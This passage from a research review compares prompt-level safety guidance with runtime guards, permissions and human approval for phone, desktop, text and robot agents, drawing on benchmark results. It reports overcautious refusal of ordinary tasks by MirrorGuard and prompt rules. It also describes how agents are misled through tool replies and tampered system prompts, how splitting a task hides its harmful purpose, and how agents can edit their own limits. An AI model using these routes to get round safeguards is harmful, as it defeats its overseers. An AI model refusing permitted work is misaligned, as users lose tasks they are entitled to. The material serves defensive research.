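Naming the hazards has the strongest support, but *IS-Bench* supplied them from its own answer key, and a real module would have to find them itself. When asked to name the hazards before planning, GPT-4o identified 53.3% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%. If a module found each hazard independently at those rates, it would name both hazards in a two-hazard task 28% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and 43% at Gemini's. The gains from listed hazards are therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what a real module would achieve.

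A module could get nearer to that limit with better visual input. Drawing boxes around the objects in the image raised the share of hazards that the models identified by 13.5% on average. Adding the models' own written descriptions of the scene didn't help and sometimes made results worse, so a module that passes on a caption in place of visual detail may have the same problem. A module could also use a specialised hazard detector. *EMBGuard* describes models with two and four billion parameters that identify hazards and explain the danger, and that perform about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

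A model's ability also seems to affect how much success it loses. In *IS-Bench*, the smallest model in a family usually lost the largest share of its success when the reasoning reminder replaced the general one.

| Family | Smallest model's loss | Larger models' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 26% to 28% |
| InternVL3 | 59% | 27% |
| InternVL2.5 | 90% | 5% to 6% |
| GPT-4o | 61% (mini) | 34% |
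| Gemini 2.5 | 13% (Flash) | 5% (Pro) |

These are relative losses calculated from the published success rates. Two of the small models completed only about a tenth of the tasks to begin with, so their percentages are unstable. Size also doesn't fully explain the losses, since GPT-4o performed best with the general reminder and its success rate still fell by a third.

*EvoSafeHarness* (Xiao, 2026) tunes the protection for each model because of such differences. The system searches for a written policy and matching code checks that suit one frozen model in one field. On one benchmark for language-model agents, it reduced average attack success from 45.6% to 10.0% and lowered task performance by 3.3 points. Because the method changes the policy and the code together, the result doesn't show how much the written guidance contributed.

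Prompt length is the weakest explanation for the drop in task success. The long causal diagrams reduced GPT-4o's success slightly or moderately, while the reasoning reminder, a general instruction, reduced it greatly. But the tasks and scoring differ too much for a fair comparison. In *Think Only When Needed*, appending any text stopped one VLA from working, though this may not apply to a VLM that can read long prompts.

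Acting safely may also lower success by requiring more actions, each of which can fail. This can't be the main reason GPT-4o and Claude succeeded less often in *IS-Bench*, because their success largely or fully recovered when the hazards were listed, even though they had to take the same precautions.

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would run the same frozen agent, on matched harmful and acceptable tasks, with:

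- no guidance;
- one general sentence;
- harmless text as long as the module's guidance;
- hazards that the module found itself;
- the correct list of hazards.

Comparing the third condition with the first would show the effect of length, and comparing the last two would show how much worse the module performs because it misses hazards. Running the fourth condition both once per task and at every step would show whether the updates help enough to justify the extra runs. Adding a version that writes the same hazards into the instruction would supply the missing measurement of how a rewriting module affects both refusal and task success in the same agent.

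## Deciding how much safety to rest on the prompt layer

The prompt layer, which consists of safety guidance and the rewriting module, works on text before the model chooses an action. Among the other safeguards, training shapes the model's choice, a runtime guard inspects the chosen action, restricted permissions limit what any action can reach, and a person can approve a step before it happens. The evidence below comes from phone, desktop and text-only agents and from simulated robots. Most of it concerns safety guidance, and only one experiment replaced the instruction.

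### What the prompt layer does well

Safety guidance takes only a few lines of text, which a developer can easily read and check. Like a rewriting module, it works with closed models and is quick to change, but it doesn't need an extra model call. According to *SkillShield* (2026), a study of coding agents, guidance influences the model throughout a session, but only while the model follows it.

In *Alignment Is Local*, An, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one line of guidance on three agents. They gave the agents phone screenshots and requests based on 43 harmful aims, such as reading out a stranger's details or turning off a security setting. The guidance told the agents to refuse risky operations, including those that violate privacy or skip a confirmation. The measure was the attack success rate, which is the share of single requests, or of whole four-turn conversations,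 in which the agent's replies advanced the harmful aim.

| Length of conversation | Model | Attack success without guidance | Attack success with guidance | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 14.5% | 25.6 |
| Single request | Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% | 23.8% | 9.9 |
| Single request | Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% | 37.2% | 39.5 |
| Four turns | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.8% | 34.9% | 27.9 |
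| Four turns | Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 44.2% | 9.3 |
| Four turns | Qwen3.7-Plus | 79.1% | 58.1% | 21.0 |

On single requests, the line lowered attack success by 10 to 40 points, and no agent refused more than 2.2% of the acceptable requests. But only 23 scenarios were acceptable, so even an agent that refused none of them could have a true over-refusal rate above 10%. The researchers scored replies without carrying out any actions, so the results don't show how many acceptable tasks the agents would have finished.

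With guidance, attack success was about 20 points higher over four turns than on single requests. A longer conversation gives the agent more chances to fail, so this increase doesn't prove that the guidance wears off. At GPT-5.6 Sol's guided rate, four independent requests would produce at least one failure 47% of the time, more than the 35% observed over four turns. For Claude and GPT, the guidance also reduced attack success by about as many points over four turns as on single requests. Only Qwen's reduction shrank much, from 40 points on single requests to 21 over four turns.

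Guidance helped less when the user did not state the harmful aim openly. The difference was 7 or 8 percentage points for each model, or about six or seven requests out of 86. That is weak evidence for any one model, but the difference was in the same direction for all three.

### When nothing in the instruction is harmful

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced OS-BLIND, a set of 300 desktop tasks with harmless instructions. In some tasks, a danger such as a fake login page is already on the screen. In others, the agent causes harm by doing what the user asked, for example by forwarding a document that contains passwords. A module that reads only the instruction has nothing to detect, but one that also looks at the first screenshot could catch some of these dangers.

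Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm on 73.0% of tasks, Claude 4.5 Opus on 48.0%, and each of six open agents on more than 90%. These rates are higher than the risk in a single run because each agent attempted every task three times, and a task counted as a successful attack if any attempt caused harm. The two Claude models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The researchers then tested two protections on 50 of the tasks on which Opus had caused harm in all three runs. One was a safety prompt telling the agent to identify and refuse harmful actions. The other was MirrorGuard, a separate model that corrects the agent's reasoning.

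| Agent | Protection | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | Safety prompt | 100% | 100% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Safety prompt | 96% | 90% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Safety prompt | 98% | 84% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Safety prompt | 100% | 50% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | MirrorGuard | 96% | 70% |
| EvoCUA-8B | MirrorGuard | 100% | 24% |

The prompt halved attack success for Opus on tasks it had always failed, which is a large effect for a paragraph of text. It did not reduce attack success for EvoCUA-8B. Ding and colleagues did not measure how the prompt affected acceptable tasks, and safety reminders have lowered task success in other tests.

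The timing of refusals helps explain why the agents missed so much. When the Claude models refused, it was almost always at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered as new screens appeared. A module that runs only at the start therefore adds protection when the agent is already most careful, which is another reason to run it at every step.

There is also some evidence that naming the harm in the instruction helps. When researchers rewrote the OS-BLIND instructions to state the harm openly, attack success fell substantially, but a module would first have to find the harm on its own.

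A written rule such as "read any script before you run it" might prevent some failures, such as the agents running setup scripts without opening them. Opus recognised a gambling site but still carried on with a task that promoted trading there, so a rule would need to cover helping with harm as well as causing it directly. Rules help less when the agent inspects a disguised threat and mistakes it for something ordinary. Opus detected some disguised threats that Sonnet missed, which suggests that the choice of model matters here.

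### How splitting a task hid its context

The attack success rate against Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 73.0% to 92.7% when it worked inside CoAct-1, a system in which one model divides the user's task into subtasks and another carries them out on screen. GPT-5 was the planner in this test, but it does not explain most of the rise, since the published category results give an overall rate of about 91% with Claude in both roles. CoAct-1 also allowed the operator up to 25 steps, while Claude alone had 15, which may explain some of the rise.

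In a more controlled test, Ding and colleagues changed only the instruction. They took 43 tasks that Claude had refused when working alone but CoAct-1 had never refused, and ran Claude alone on three versions of each.

| Instruction given to Claude | Attack success |
|---|---|
| User's original instruction | 27.9% |
| Planner's subtasks, joined together | 79.1% |
| Instruction that Claude reconstructed from the subtasks | 86.1% |

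Splitting the instruction into subtasks hid the user's overall purpose, which had helped Claude recognise that the situation was unsafe. Claude could not recover that purpose even with the first screenshot. The researchers chose tasks on which the two systems had behaved differently, so the 51-point rise is probably larger than the average effect.

This is close to a direct test of a rewriting module, because the agent received a replacement instruction and its weights stayed the same. The planner was meant to help, not to conceal anything. A module that breaks a task into steps could likewise weaken an agent's refusals, much as one that sanitises wording can remove evidence of harm.

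A developer can give the agent the user's original instruction alongside the steps, although this test did not include that version. The developer can also check for harm before dividing the task. In a separate test on 80 tasks, the planner refused 5 when each subtask covered at most two steps and 15 when it described the whole task in one piece, but it still let the other 65 through.

### Correcting the agent's reasoning instead

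MirrorGuard rewrites text at a different point from the modules discussed so far. Many agents write a short thought before each action, such as "I need to open the terminal". In Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, a small VLM reads this thought, the current screenshot and the history, and returns a corrected thought. With mₜ for the agent's thought, hₜ for the history and R for the corrector,

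m′ₜ = R(mₜ, Iₜ, hₜ),

and the agent chooses its action from m′ₜ. The method works only if the developer can read and replace the agent's reasoning, which Ding and colleagues could not do with the Claude models.

Training the corrector mattered more than its size. Zhang and colleagues gave the same written instructions to an untrained VLM with 72 billion parameters and to their trained one with 7 billion. On a benchmark of risky desktop tasks, the untrained corrector lowered one agent's unsafe rate from 62.9% to 49.1%, and the trained one lowered it to 7.7%.

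The two papers disagree about how often MirrorGuard refuses ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues report an average refusal rate of 5.13% on 39 ordinary desktop tasks across six agents. Ding and colleagues report that it refused 17 of 36, or 47%, on the same small test set. The 47% figure seems to come from EvoCUA-8B, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, so MirrorGuard may suit some agents much better than others. If that figure is right, some of MirrorGuard's large safety gain on EvoCUA-8B came from refusing tasks whether or not they were harmful. Neither paper reports the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed with MirrorGuard.

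### Which sources a reminder can reach

An attacker can also reach an agent through content the user never sees. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Risky-Bench*, tested seven text-only agents that order food, book services and plan travel. They put harmful content in different places, then added a reminder of the applicable safety rules to the system prompt. The results below are averages for the food-delivery tasks. In the last two rows, the rates without a reminder are calculated from the results for each agent.

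| Source of the harmful content | No reminder | Reminder | Share of successful attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 20.3% | 4.6% | 77% |
| Environment, such as a product description | 11.1% | 4.4% | 60% |
| Reply from a tool | 74.3% | 45.3% | 39% |
| Agent's own system prompt | 69.1% | 43.4% | 37% |

The reminder lowered attack success by more percentage points for the last two sources. But more than 40% of those attacks still succeeded, because agents tend to trust tool replies and system text by default. A rewriting module that handles only the user's instruction covers one of the less dangerous sources in this test and does not process tool replies.

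The reminder listed the rules that the test covered, so a general warning might be less effective. Zheng and colleagues also did not report how the reminder affected ordinary orders.

Extended reasoning is not a reliable alternative. Turning it on raised the success of attacks through a tampered system prompt in all four models tested, by up to 42 points. The models tended to produce justifications for following the tampered text.

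Adding more text to a system prompt that someone else can edit is a poor defence. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) examines a related problem, in which the policy is a file that the agent can change. It finds that prohibitions in the prompt help only modestly, because the model compares them with the request rather than with the effect of the action. "Tidy up the settings file" may not look like a request to remove a safety limit, even if that is the result. Denying the agent permission to edit the file avoids the problem.

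### The same policy as text and as enforcement

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of applying the same safety policy to a text-only agent, either by putting it in the prompt or by having a program check every tool call before it takes effect. The program identifies what the action would do, what it would affect and which document or tool led to it. The agent can use information from untrusted content, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action. The program can allow the action, ask the user, run it in isolation or block it.

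| Protection, GPT-5.4-mini | Attack success | Acceptable tasks completed | Clearly excessive caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% | 0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% | 0% |
| Full runtime guard | 4% | 75% | 6% |

The test had 100 malicious tasks and 50 acceptable ones. The prompt stopped about five more attacks than no protection did, which could be chance. The guard reduced useful work by 11 points, which could also be chance for this model alone, but three other models lost 12 to 18 points on the same tasks. On a second benchmark, which covers attacks hidden in add-on skills, the guard reduced useful work by at most 4 points. The loss from enforcement therefore depends heavily on the agent's tasks.

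The prompt lost no useful tasks here, so a developer could add it first and then ask whether the guard is worth its extra cost. Let s be the share of tasks that involve an attack, L the cost of a successful attack and V the value of a completed acceptable task. From the table, adding the guard is worthwhile when

0.13 × s × L > 0.11 × (1 − s) × V.

If 1% of tasks involve an attack, the guard is worth using only when a successful attack does more harm than about 84 useful tasks are worth. If 10% do, that number falls to about 8. The guard could easily be worth using for an agent that can send payments, but probably not for one that only summarises public web pages. A developer could also limit the guard to tools that can do serious harm, which should preserve more of the useful work.

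Guards also add delay. *AgentBouncer* (Joos, 2026) reports that a guard for software engineering agents added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each ordinary task. That is a longer delay than Watts and Cui's rewriter adds, although delay matters more for a robot waiting to move than for a program running in the background.

Other studies of language-model agents also support enforcement over prompt-level defences. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested defences against instructions hidden in content the agent reads. A system that enforced rules in the operating system had a defence success rate more than 15 times that of either of two prompt-level methods, with similar task performance. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the prompt-level methods must have scored below 7%. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* also cites two studies, one covering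 29 models, in which enforcement generalised to new cases and prompt defences did not.

A guard for a computer-use agent is harder to build than one for a text agent because a click is only a pair of screen coordinates, while a tool call might name the file to delete or the person to email. The guard has to work out from the screenshot what the click will do. *Kairos* (2026) describes checks at the tool interface and at the system boundary as complementary, because tool-interface checks have more information about what an action means and system-boundary checks miss fewer actions. A click that deletes a local file appears as a deletion at the system boundary. A payment on a website may look like ordinary web traffic there, so it needs a check on the page itself or approval from the user.

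### Guards also miss careless actions

A guard can enforce its decision, but it still has to recognise the danger. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) introduces 45 desktop tasks with harmless instructions and a tempting unsafe shortcut. In one, the agent must clear the user's YouTube history and leave the rest of the browsing history alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete the ordinary version of every task.

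Without a guard, the agent completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. The researchers then added a Gemini 3 Pro guard that could reject an action and explain why. The guard made one unsafe run safe and stopped two others, one that had been unsafe and one that had been safe. The agent still completed 28 tasks safely, and unsafe completions fell to 15.

This was the best of the guards tested, with 79.9% accuracy on single actions overall but only 50.0% on actions from these 45 tasks. The guard is itself a prompted model, so even with the check outside the agent, a prompted model still has to judge a complicated screen.

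Restricted permissions help with some of these cases because they don't depend on recognising the danger. If the agent can write to only one folder, it can't overwrite files elsewhere. But if the agent is allowed to delete browsing history, permissions can't separate the entries it should delete from the ones it should keep. A backup or a list for the user to approve would be more useful there.

### Robots and dangers that develop over time

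The tests in *RoboSafe* used three household agents in simulation, all running on GPT-4o. Averaged across the three, the results were as follows.

| Protection | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 74.9% | 39.1% |
| A model that checks each action (ThinkSafe) | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

Here the prompt reduced useful work far more than the best guard did, the reverse of the result in *AIRGuard*. It lowered safe task completion by 57 points but reduced harm by only about 9 points. Safety guidance can therefore block much of an agent's useful work even though it is easy to write. ThinkSafe prevented most of the harm, but it also stopped most of the useful work.

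RoboSafe runs two checks before each action. First, a VLM looks at the scene, retrieves similar past cases and writes short rules that a program can execute, such as a rule against turning on a microwave with a fork inside. The second check compares the action with the robot's recent history. For example, if the robot turned on a stove and did not turn it off within the allowed number of steps, the system inserts the missing action and returns to the original plan.

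The second check deals with dangers that an instruction-level module can address only before the robot acts. A module could add turning the stove off to "turn on the stove, then slice an apple", but it could not check whether the robot did so. On long tasks that required such precautions, the agents made safe plans 10.0% of the time with no protection, 9.3% with safety rules in the prompt and 36.7% with RoboSafe. Even with RoboSafe, most plans were unsafe or incomplete.

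A rewriting module could still be useful. The danger is clear from the wording of some hazardous instructions, such as "Put fork into microwave and turn it on", and a module could block those before the robot started, but the tests did not include such a module. RoboSafe's initial safety examples came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, so its results may be weaker in unfamiliar homes. It stopped both of the hazardous tasks the researchers tried on a physical arm, but two tasks are too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

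### Dividing the work

The prompt layer is best suited to dangers that are evident in the instruction or that the module can identify in the image. If a mistake would be serious, the developer also needs a safeguard that works when the model doesn't follow the prompt. For some actions, the agent should ask for consent rather than refuse. An and colleagues, for instance, treat confirmation as the right response to a payment or an operation that exceeds the agent's authority.

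Few studies compared the layers directly, so several of these assignments are judgements based on the nearest evidence.

| Danger | Main safeguard | Second safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user openly asks for something harmful | Prompt layer | Model's training | One line of guidance lowered attack success by 10 to 40 points on phone agents (An and colleagues). |
| The harmful aim is unstated or emerges over several turns | Model's training | Runtime guard | With guidance, 35% to 58% of four-turn attacks still succeeded (An and colleagues). The study did not test a guard. |
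| The instruction is harmless but the screen is dangerous | Model's training | Runtime guard at every step | Attack success ranged from 48% for Claude 4.5 Opus to over 90% for open agents. A safety prompt halved it for Opus on 50 hard tasks and did nothing for EvoCUA-8B (Ding and colleagues). |
| The agent does an acceptable task carelessly | Restricted permissions | A person, before steps that are hard to undo | A guard lowered unsafe completions only from 37.8% to 33.3% (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan). The study did not test permissions. |
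| A document or tool reply misleads the agent | Runtime guard | Restricted permissions | The policy lowered attack success from 22% to 17% as text and to 4% as a guard (Qin and colleagues). |
| Someone changes the agent's system prompt or settings | Restricted permissions | Runtime guard | With a reminder, 43.4% of attacks through the system prompt still succeeded (Zheng and colleagues). |
| A robot's action is dangerous because of the scene or the order of events | Runtime guard | Prompt layer that names the hazard | The guard lowered hazardous execution from 84.1% to 4.8% and raised safe planning on long tasks from 10.0% to 36.7% (*RoboSafe*). |
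| A payment, deletion or account change needs the user's consent | A person | Runtime guard that pauses the action | Confirmation is the expected response to payments in one test (An and colleagues), but no study here measured how many mistakes people catch. |
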